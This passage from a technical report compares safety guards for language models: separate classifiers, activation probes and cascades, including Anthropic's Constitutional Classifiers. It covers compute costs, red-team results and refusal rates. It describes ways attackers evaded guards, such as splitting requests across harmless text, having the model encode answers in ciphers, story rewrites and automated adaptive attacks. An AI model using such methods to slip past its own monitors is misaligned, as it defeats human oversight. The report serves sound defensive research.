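In one test, the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts than the larger version, largely because it flagged more prompts of every kind. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten guards 1,445 prompts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 classified 59.9% correctly, compared with 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller version also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one. An operator could get a similar effect by lowering the larger guard's threshold.

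Young also found that a smaller guard caught more harmful prompts than a larger one in Google's ShieldGemma family. The version with 2 billion parameters caught 45% and the one with 9 billion caught 32%, while their false positive rates were close, at 6% and 4%. On 145 new prompts that Young wrote for the study, however, the larger version was slightly ahead, at 29.7% correct against 27.6%.

Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts. The new set is small, and many of its prompts resemble ordinary business or research requests, so some of the drop may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. Whatever the cause, a high benchmark score was a poor guide to performance on new prompts, even for a relatively large guard.

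### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use a fixed set of prompts, but a real attacker can see what a guard blocks and try again. *WARD* (2026), which covers guards for web-browsing agents, found that existing guards failed more often as an adaptive attacker got more attempts. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that extra training nearly closed one route of attack, at least for the kinds of attack the paper lists.

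Design can make up for some of the weakness of small models. *SpanGuard* (2026) studied defences against instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. PromptArmor, an existing defence, uses a language model to judge the whole input at once, and let through markedly more attacks as that model got smaller. SpanGuard divides the input into short blocks first, and its success rate against attacks stayed high even with much smaller models. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a group of very small classifiers, with about 0.05 billion parameters in total, outperformed much larger models on some unseen attack prompts, though larger models still led in some settings. Its developers attribute the small classifiers' performance to the variety of attacks in the training data.

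These studies concern prompts and agents' inputs. They make it plausible that larger guards resist attacks better, but they don't measure how much size helps a guard that reads streamed answers.

### One comparison worked through

Oblakov and colleagues' test includes 61 harmful and 884 safe answers in Russian, which allow a rough comparison of compute and errors for two sizes of Qwen3Guard-Gen. The published rates and F1 scores imply that the small guard missed 24 harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 8 safe ones, while the large guard missed 16 and wrongly flagged about 4.

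Suppose that 1,000 out of a million answers are harmful. Suppose also that the guard protects a model with 27 billion parameters and that both models process every token once.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 1.2 billion | 16 billion |
| Compute overhead | 2% | 30% |
| Harmful answers missed, per million answers | 393 | 262 |
| False alarms, per million answers | about 9,000 | about 4,500 |

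The larger guard catches 131 more harmful answers and raises about 4,500 fewer false alarms. Because it makes fewer errors of both kinds, a different threshold doesn't explain its advantage. Its extra computation equals 27% of the guarded model's, enough to generate 274,000 more answers, or about 2,100 for each additional harmful answer caught.

Few operators would use that much computation to catch one more insult, but they might to stop instructions for a weapon. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the larger guard catches only 13 more harmful answers per million, and each additional catch takes about 21,000 answers' worth of computation. The number of false alarms it avoids hardly changes with the share of harmful traffic, so for most services, fewer false alarms would be its main benefit. Even so, at one harmful answer in 1,000, only about 14% of the larger guard's flags would be correct,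 compared with 6% for the smaller one.

The version with 4 billion parameters falls between the small and large ones. It missed 20 of the 61 harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 5 of the safe ones. Compared with the small version, it achieves half of the large version's reduction in misses and about three-quarters of its reduction in false alarms, with slightly less than half of the extra computation.

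These numbers are rough because the difference in misses comes from only eight answers, though the difference goes in the same direction on the much larger set of disguised requests, which has 2,756 harmful examples. The guards also received each answer without its prompt, which probably made the task harder than it would be for an exchange classifier. The benefit of size varies between families. In the same test, YuFeng-XGuard, another guard that comes in two sizes, missed 49% of the harmful answers with 0.6 billion parameters and 43% with 8 billion.

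An operator can also reduce misses without using a larger model. HaloGuard improved with better data, and Oblakov and colleagues' own guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, missed 10 of the 61 harmful answers, fewer than the largest Qwen guard did. But their guard wrongly flagged 23 of the safe answers, a rate that would produce about 26,000 false alarms per million answers.

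## Experiments that reuse the guarded model's own computation

A separate guard of any size has to process the whole conversation, even though the guarded model has already done so. For every token, each layer of the guarded model produces a list of numbers called activations, which encode information about the text so far. If a user asks for help growing a pathogen, the activations usually reflect that, because the model's next words depend on it. A classifier that takes activations as input can therefore be tiny, like the linear probe that adds about 0.001% to the guarded model's computation.

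A guard can reuse the guarded model's computation only if it leaves that model unchanged. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built one guard by lightly fine-tuning a copy of the guarded model. Even light fine-tuning changed the copy's activations, so the guard could not reuse the original's and had to process all the text again, which doubled the computation. The designs in this section freeze the guarded model and train only a small addition to it.

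These guards also need access to the model's activations. A closed model's API returns only text, so only the model's developer or someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can use them.

### Anthropic's 2025 comparison

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes and partly retrained models with separate guard models of four sizes. They trained them all on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. The team generated the prompts with Claude 3.5 models and disguised some with jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages.

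The probes differed in how they combined scores from many tokens. A mean probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long text has little effect on the result. If each token in a 20-token dangerous passage scores 0.9 and the other 980 tokens in the prompt score 0.05, the average is only 0.07. An exponential moving average (EMA) probe keeps a running score, which it updates by averaging the newest token's score with the previous running score, and it reports the highest value reached. In this example, the running score passes 0.8 within four tokens of the start of the dangerous passage.

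A suffix probe appends a question of about 90 words to the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the end of the question. The retrained-layer design uses the same question, but copies the guarded model's last layer and trains the copy to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not". The layers below stay shared.

| Design | Assumed compute overhead | Detection | May delay the first token |
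|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard, XS | 0.6% | Weakest separate guard | No |
| Separate guard, S | 2% | Better than XS | No |
| Separate guard, M | 9% | Better than S | No |
| Separate guard, L | 25% | Best of the four | No |
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below XS | No |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between S and M | No |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between S and M | Yes |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as L | Yes |

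The retrained layer performed as well as a guard with about six times the overhead. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. Compared with separate guards of similar performance, the retrained models did worse on data like their training set but better on unfamiliar prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this advantage comes from building on a larger model.

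The overhead figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The 0.1% figure for a probe is probably far too high, since counting operations for a model like Gemma 3 27B gives about a hundredth of that. The figures for the two designs with a suffix depend heavily on prompt length. The question is roughly 120 tokens long, so it adds about 3% to a 4,000-token prompt but about 12% to a 1,000-token prompt.

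The suffix also explains the last column of the table. The guarded model has to process the question after the prompt, which can delay the first token of the answer. If this takes a separate pass, it would add at least 16 milliseconds for Gemma 3 27B on an H100, about as long as generating one more token. A small separate guard processes a slightly longer text than the guarded model, but it runs in parallel and finishes sooner. The retrained layer therefore uses less computation than the L guard but may make the user wait longer.

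All of these results are for prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose prompts because a prompt classifier processes the same text as the guarded model, which makes it easy to share computation, and because most of the tokens a model processes are input. The retrained layer's 4.25% would not apply to a streamed answer if the classifier had to process its question again at every check. Checking a 500-token answer every 20 tokens would require processing the question 25 times, which adds about 3,000 tokens. An EMA probe avoids this repeated processing because it updates one number per token.

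The test included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous biology questions and 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, people Anthropic had recruited to attack an earlier safeguard. The team measured detection at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with half the weight on rates below 1%. This measure suits a product with mostly harmless traffic better than an F1 score does. The comparison may still favour reuse, because more training data or training on a larger model's outputs could have improved the small separate guards.

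The designs that needed little compute also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. When the second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model, the EMA probe and the retrained layer each cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of detection. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged.

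### Training a probe on unfinished answers

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a way to train a probe for streamed answers from one label per exchange, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their probe calculates the probability of harm at token t as:

probability of harm = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from every layer at that token, W is the list of trained weights and b is a constant. The function σ converts the sum, called a logit, into a probability. A logit of −4 gives a probability of about 2%, a logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of +3 gives about 95%.

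During training, the team averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of +12 and the 15 before it have −4, the average is −3, so the single high logit does not trigger the probe. In use, the probe keeps an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing one number rather than the last 16 logits.

Smoothing also slows detection. If the logits jump from −4 to +4 when the harmful text begins, a 16-token average takes eight harmful tokens to reach zero, or 0.4 seconds at 20 tokens a second. The actual delay depends on how quickly the moving average discounts old scores. In the team's tests, windows shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

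The remaining problem is that a harmful answer can start with harmless text. Suppose two answers begin with the same chemistry background, and one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. If every token is trained with the label of its whole exchange, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe then does best in training by scoring the opening at 50%, even though it is harmless. StreamGuard's developers wanted a score like this, which forecasts whether the answer will become harmful, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted the score to rise only when the harmful part appears.

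They solved this by weighting the training loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, towards the tokens that the probe considers most harmful:

loss = sum over tokens of (weight × prediction error)

weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ) / sum of exp(z̄) over all tokens

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged logit. The full formula divides each logit by a temperature, which the team set to 1.

Suppose the first 100 tokens of a harmful exchange each have an averaged logit of −4 and the last 20 each have +3. With equal weights, the opening gets 83% of the total weight and the loss is about 3.4, so training would push the opening's scores up. With the new weights, the opening gets less than 0.5% and the loss is 0.07. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part as harmful.

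The same weighting penalizes false alarms, any of which could cut off a harmless answer. If one position in a harmless 120-token exchange has an averaged logit of +3 and the others have −4, that position gets about 90% of the weight, and the loss is 2.8, compared with 0.04 under equal weights.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the averaging and the weighting separately. Each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than training on the highest score so far, even though that method more closely matches how a streaming guard makes decisions. Training on the highest score can be hard because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights at each step.

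### The test on 7,000 attacks

The team trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of its training exchanges because using more did not help. It then tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data.

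The two external classifiers were a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and an in-house model about a third of its size. The team set every threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. At that setting, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as Haiku. Probes that read only some of the layers did worse.

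These figures show how many harmful answers the probe flagged, but not how early. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even after the model had written the dangerous part. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the share of successful attacks.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. The team averaged the two logits, so a confident score from one can outweigh a mild score from the other. If the probe gives −1 and the classifier gives +3, the average is +1, which is a probability of 73%. The pair also did better than the two external classifiers together, even though the probe adds almost no compute. The probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the smaller external classifier's scores did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the Haiku classifier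 missed.

The team chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which usually makes results look too good. This probably made little difference for the pair that combined the probe with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked nearly as well as the best ones.

The team then combined the probe and the Haiku classifier in a cascade, running the classifier only when the probe's score passed a threshold. The cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. The Haiku classifier accounted for nearly all of that computation, so it must have handled only about 1% of the load.

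The hundredfold saving applies to that dataset and threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more attacks also sends more harmless exchanges to the second stage. A later version of the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic in production, which by the same arithmetic would be an 18-fold saving.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. WildChat is a poor guide to this problem because few of its users are likely to ask about toxicology or virology. A probe with a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations could have a much higher rate on a biologist's. In a cascade, the second stage can clear many of these false alarms, but the additional checks take more compute.

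### Other designs and their overhead

ShieldHead (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025), one of the earlier designs for streamed text, adds a small neural network beside the layer that chooses the next token. In their tests, it took 0.4 milliseconds per token, less than 1% of the 48 milliseconds an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to generate the token.

ShieldHead's percentage overhead would be higher on faster software. Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for a Llama model of the same size. If ShieldHead still took 0.4 milliseconds per token, it would add about 4%, though better software might speed up the head too. Even at 0.4 milliseconds per token, the delay would be small, adding 0.2 seconds to a 500-token answer.

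The size of the guarded model hardly affected ShieldHead's accuracy in classifying answers. With Google's Gemma 2 models, its average F1 score was 83.6 at 2 billion parameters, 84.3 at 9 billion and 84.6 at 27 billion. Operators of small open-weight models can therefore get most of the benefit, at least on ordinary benchmarks.

ShieldHead scores each token from that token's activations alone. Kelp, a 20-million-parameter guard from Alibaba, also keeps a compact memory of the risk so far and updates it with each token. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete timings for any of these designs. With a 1,000-token prompt, the guarded model took 22.68 seconds to write 1,024 tokens without Kelp and 23.10 seconds with it. Kelp therefore added about 0.4 milliseconds per token, or 1.9%.

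Kelp's share of the time is much larger than its share of the operations. Its 20 million parameters are about 0.25% of the 8 billion in Qwen3-8B, the default guarded model for text. Small calculations take disproportionately long on a fast chip, as they do in small separate guards, so the 0.001% figure for a linear probe does not predict its delay.

Li, Wu and colleagues also measured how well each guard works when any flagged token stops the answer. On one benchmark, ShieldHead's F1 score was 59 when it judged finished answers, but fell to 33 when it judged every token. Kelp's fell only from 85 to 83. The researchers reimplemented ShieldHead because its training code was unavailable, so its scores may be too low.

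Kelp's training handles the harmless opening more crudely than Anthropic's. It treats the first 10 tokens of every answer as harmless, makes the last 10 match the answer's label, and penalises scores that fall as the answer proceeds. This works for an answer that turns harmful and stays harmful, but it trains the guard incorrectly when a harmful answer is only a few words long.

The adapters from Krishna and colleagues at Apple are closer to a complete second model. The largest kind is a scaled-down copy of the guarded model that runs alongside it and reads activations from every layer. All the adapters add less than 1% to the guarded model's operations, while a separate guard the same size as the guarded model adds 100%. These figures are calculated and don't measure how long the adapters take to run.

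This study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On harmful answers from one benchmark, the largest adapter on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a separate guard with 25 million parameters and 0.91 for one with 7 billion. The small guard did much worse at detecting claims in a summary that the source text did not support, scoring 0.61, while the adapter and the 7-billion-parameter guard both scored 0.88. With two other guarded models, the full-size separate guard scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the adapter.

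In *ForeSight* (September 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues describe a method that makes its prediction from the activations at the first token of the answer. It selects the most informative activations and merges those that behave alike, which reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 in one test, and then classifies the result. The researchers report that the classifier takes 0.0076 milliseconds per answer. It runs once instead of at every token, so its compute overhead is negligible.

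ForeSight's accuracy is much less certain than its speed. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the reported F1 score of 83.1 and accuracy of 98.9% would result from catching one harmful answer and making one mistake in a set of 94 answers, so the test contained only one or two harmful answers. Wang and colleagues also kept only answers on which three judge models agreed, which removed the hardest cases. ForeSight tended to flag safe answers to alarming prompts and to miss harmful answers that came with disclaimers. A guard that runs only at the first token cannot correct either mistake later.

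| Design | Reported overhead | How the developers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | 0.4 ms per token, under 1% | Timed |
| Kelp | 0.42 ms per token, 1.9% | Timed over 1,024 tokens |
| Apple's adapters | Under 1% of operations | Calculated |
| ForeSight | 0.0076 ms per answer | Timed, classifier only |

### Long texts and deliberate attacks

Google DeepMind found that a probe can fail on text unlike its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed probes that Google now uses with Gemini. Like Anthropic's 2025 study, it covers prompts, and the team did not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through.

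On short prompts, the probes were competitive with full language models. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite, and ran at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. The weighted error also includes long prompts and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. A cascade that sent the probe's least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

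The simpler probes failed on prompts of close to a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks. A linear probe with a moving average, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 study, missed only 2% but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. This probe keeps its highest score, so false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer.

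The selected probe finds the most suspicious stretch of 10 tokens and gives more weight to the informative tokens within it. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although the team trained it only on short ones. Training on long texts also worked, but took 22 times as much computation. The longest exchanges in Anthropic's test of 7,000 attacks had 20,000 tokens, so its results provide little evidence about conversations anywhere near a million tokens.

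Deliberate attacks are harder to detect. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as stories. Their selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. They also tried an attacker that kept revising its prompts in response to feedback, but it was no more effective than a single rewrite. They conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

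Anthropic's offline results do not show how well the probes withstand attackers who target them. The red-teamers in the 2025 study had attacked different Claude models and had no access to the new detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a probe may be easier to defeat when attackers target it directly, partly because it sits inside the model under attack. A cascade adds another weakness, since the strong classifier never receives a prompt that the first stage fails to flag.

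In a later, more encouraging test, red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's production system, whose first stage is a probe, and found one high-risk vulnerability. They attacked the whole system, so the result does not show how well the probe would withstand attacks on its own.

### A new probe for every model

A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because other models represent the same text with different numbers. Even fine-tuning that model can shift its activations enough to make the probe unreliable. A separate guard takes text as input, so an operator can keep it when the guarded model changes.

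Training the replacement is fairly quick. Kelp took about an hour to train on 9,000 examples, and each ForeSight training run took less than an hour on four GPUs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that they could train several probes at once while running the guarded model, which was faster than storing its activations and reloading them. *TrajGuard*, a 2026 design that tracks how the activations change during an answer, doesn't require training a separate safety model.

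Collecting labelled answers from each new model would take longer, but developers can reuse some of the labelled answers from earlier models. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B on answers from other models. Training on answers from Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training on Qwen3-8B's own, while answers from a Llama model worked noticeably worse. Mixing answers from several models reduced the drop in performance.

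The developer still has to set new thresholds, check the false alarms on harmless science and have people attack the new version. That work takes much longer than an hour of training, and using a smaller probe doesn't reduce it. The compute saved on every token can easily justify the work for a model with heavy traffic. For a small service that changes models often, a separate guard may be cheaper overall even though it uses more compute.

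## Costs estimated on real user traffic

A cascade's compute use depends on how often ordinary conversations trigger its second stage, which can't be measured from recorded attacks. Anthropic has estimated this compute use from conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Its Constitutional Classifiers are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the compute they added fell from an estimated 23.7% to about 1%. Most of the saving came from a better design, but some came from newer models and software that other operators may not have.

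### The 2025 system

The first version used an input classifier that read the prompt and a streaming output classifier that read the answer without the prompt. The output classifier had a token-level head and kept a cache, so it processed each token of the answer once. The software stopped the answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to predict from every prefix whether the full answer would be harmful. Training minimised this loss:

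loss = λ × error in predicting the next token + sum over all prefixes of (error in predicting the full answer's label)

The first part makes the classifier keep predicting text as it did before, so that it doesn't fit the training labels too closely. The constant λ sets the weight of this part. In the second part, every prefix gets the label of the whole answer. Developers of later token-level guards avoided such labels because they mark harmless openings as harmful, but the labels make sense for forecasting whether the whole answer will be harmful. If 2 in 10 training answers with the same opening turn out harmful, the classifier does best by scoring that opening at 0.2.

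Once the software has stopped an answer, it cannot take the decision back, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that highest score makes false alarms expensive. Suppose one token near the start of a harmless 400-token answer scores 0.9. If each position counts only its own score, the mistake adds 2.3 to the loss once. If each position counts the highest score so far, it adds at least 2.3 at nearly all 400 positions. Training on the highest score alone is difficult, however, so the 2025 team suggested a compromise, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe:

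prediction = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the classifier first learns from every token and only later from the highest score.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added an estimated 23.7% to compute. The compute estimate does not measure how long users waited.

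In an earlier prototype, the software around the classifier could release up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. That is about 95 words, or more than six seconds of text at 20 tokens a second. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and because of this fault, one of them seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a subject, even though the classifier had flagged the answers correctly. Calculating compute would not have revealed the fault, so an operator has to test the path from the flag to the user's screen as well as the classifier.

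### Four systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems. The first is Anthropic's later version of the two-guard design, whose compute is set to 100 as the baseline.

| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
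| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer counts as useful if it scores at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

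The compute differences are large, but the vulnerability rates come from very few events. Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in the first system, 2 in the second, 5 in the third and 1 in the last. If the last system were only as robust as the first, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in its 198,000 attack queries, and at most one about 12% of the time. The last system is probably more robust than the first, but one vulnerability is too little evidence to rank it above the exchange classifier.

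For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to the newer systems. However, the rate in the table excludes the universal jailbreaks that experts outside the bounty programme found for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools.

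### Judging the prompt and answer together

Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier because attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. Some spread a harmful request across harmless-looking text so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer in a code that only someone who had read the prompt could understand. The 2025 team had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, but the output classifier could not recognise any that got through.

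The exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone, then the prompt together with the answer as it is generated. Anthropic reused its existing input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, rather than training a new model. Attackers found vulnerabilities at less than half the earlier rate, though this figure again comes from only two cases. A guard trained to classify inputs might be expected to judge the prompt and neglect the answer, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did.

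The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute because the older system used a smaller model for the answer. Both ran a Haiku-sized model on the prompt. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the increase implies that answers made up at least a third of the text. The increase would be much smaller for a service with long prompts and short answers, and larger for one with short prompts and long answers.

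### Screening with a small model, then with a probe

To reduce compute, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The team set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of recorded attacks. This threshold sent about 10% of real traffic to the second stage, and requiring the first stage to catch more attacks would have raised the share.

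OpenAI's cascade has a different first stage, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a fast classifier that recognises high-risk topics, such as biology, and passes those conversations to a model that uses more compute. Recognising a topic is easier than detecting an attack, but a topic filter also escalates ordinary homework questions. Its escalation rate will depend mainly on how many users ask about the topic, so a cascade with the same filter would use far more compute at a medical school than in a general chatbot.

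The final system replaces the small first-stage model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

In Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The second stage cleared about 99% of those, so the full system flagged only 0.05% of all exchanges. The probe would have stopped the full 5.5% if it had been used alone at the same threshold.

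### Where the savings came from

The final system uses about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier, a figure Cunningham and colleagues round to 40. The reduction comes from newer models and better software as well as the cascade, and their published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

The second stage of the two-stage cascade uses about 23% of the cascade's compute, or 6.4 of 27.8 units. It handles 10% of traffic, so running it on all traffic would take about 64 units, compared with 150 for the older exchange classifier.

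| Arrangement | Relative compute | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Older exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | |
| Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic | about 64 | 2.3 times |
| Small model first, 10% escalated | 27.8 | 2.3 times |
| Probe first, 5.5% escalated | 3.5 | 7.9 times |

Newer models and software thus account for a factor of about 2.3, and the design for a factor of about 18. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier, which would put the second row at 50 units and leave a factor of 14 for the design. The figure of 64 fits their other numbers better, since 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, the value they report for the final system. With either figure, most of the 40-fold saving comes from the design.

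The first cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, a reported saving of 81%. New models and software accounted for a factor of at least 2.3, so an operator who copied only the two-stage design would have saved at most about 57%.

Removing the small first-stage model accounts for 21.4 units of the reduction in the last step, from 27.8 units to 3.5. The lower escalation rate accounts for the other 2.9.

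An operator who added such a probe to the older exchange classifier, without Anthropic's newer models and software, would need about 8 units of compute if 5.5% of traffic still went to the second stage. That is more than twice what the final system uses, but one-eighteenth of what the exchange classifier uses alone. All of these figures assume that escalated exchanges are about average in length.

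### Forty times cheaper, 3.5% and 1%

Anthropic compares the final system's compute with three baselines. The system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and 3.5% as much as the system with two separate guards. If applied to Claude Opus 4, it would use roughly 1% as much compute as the model itself.

The second and third figures agree fairly well. If the two-guard system added 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The comparison is only approximate because the 23.7% is for the 2025 classifiers with an earlier guarded model, and Anthropic changed the two-guard design before using it as the baseline.

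The same conversion gives rough overheads for the other systems, depending on whether it starts from the 23.7% or the 1%. The exchange classifier would add 36% to 43%, the two-stage cascade 7% to 8%, and the Haiku 4.5 classifier 15% to 18% if it ran on all traffic with no first stage. A 4-billion-parameter guard beside Gemma 3 27B also has an overhead of 15%, although Anthropic has not disclosed the sizes of its models.

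The 1% is also relative to Opus 4's compute, but the shadow deployment ran on Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic sells at a lower price. A guard needs about the same compute whichever model it guards, so its percentage overhead is higher for a smaller model. If Sonnet 4.5 needs a third as much compute per token as Opus 4, the same checks would add about 3%. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual figure without the model sizes.

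Differences between the guarded models matter less for the relative compute in the table. Those ratios follow from each guard's size and the share of traffic it processes, which suggests they compare only the guards' compute. Cunningham and colleagues also expect comparable vulnerability rates, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Sonnet and Opus users may still ask different questions, which would change the escalation and refusal rates.

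### Refusals

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% with the final system. The differences from the other systems in the January paper are much smaller. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that of the version with two separate guards, which refused 0.073% of traffic, and higher than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%.

Anthropic measured the first three systems in their first week in production and the last one over a month in shadow deployment, on a different model. A gap of 140 refusals per million could easily come from a different mix of users, so the higher rate does not show that the probe made the system worse. But the figures do not support the idea that each redesign reduced refusals along with compute.

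These rates also count every refused request, including any from real attackers, so they are an upper limit on false alarms. Even if every refusal in the shadow deployment was a mistake, the system would wrongly stop only one request in 2,000. But almost all of those refusals probably fall on people who work with chemistry or biology, who would then be refused much more often than the average user.

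Anthropic has since accepted far more false alarms for a stronger model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it expected the classifiers to flag many harmless biology questions and send them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends this as a tradeoff for making the model available for other subjects without risking a catastrophe. In the week of the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The same question got a normal answer within days.

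The 0.05% refusal rate and the compute estimate both depend on the threshold chosen for Sonnet 4.5, and neither carries over to other models. If a stricter policy raised the escalation rate from 5.5% to 20%, for example, the system would need about 13 units of compute instead of 3.5, or roughly 4% of Opus 4's compute.

Anthropic tested an automated attacker on three generations of its production biology classifiers, which people had attacked for bounties between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The automated attacker beat the best human attack on 23 of 24 question-classifier pairs and matched it on the other. It needed one or two days, compared with weeks or months of bounty time. The January vulnerability rates came from human attackers, so they may understate how quickly someone with such a tool could find a weakness.

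### Who has to wait

Cunningham and colleagues do not report response times for any of the four systems. But a cascade delays only the exchanges it escalates, so about 5.5% of traffic in the final system could be delayed.

The average is a poor summary of the delay that escalation adds. Suppose the second stage takes 300 milliseconds and the product holds the text until it finishes. With 5.5% of exchanges escalated, the average delay over all exchanges is 16.5 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, and the median is almost zero. But the 95th percentile is 300 milliseconds, because more than 5% of exchanges wait for the second stage. If the escalation rate were 4%, the 95th percentile would fall to almost zero, although the second stage would be just as slow.

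The delay also depends on how often a single answer reaches the second stage. If the probe's score stays above the threshold, the classifier may have to judge each new batch of tokens, though a cache can make every pass after the first quick. To know what users experience, an operator would need the distribution of delays among escalated exchanges, preferably by conversation length, because the first pass takes longest in long conversations. Anthropic's published estimates do not include this distribution.

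A shadow deployment could measure how long the second stage takes to reach a verdict, but not how people respond to blocked answers. Users may rephrase and try again, which adds traffic, and some of the rephrased requests will also go to the second stage. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to a classifier that never blocks them.

### Asking Claude to judge its own conversation

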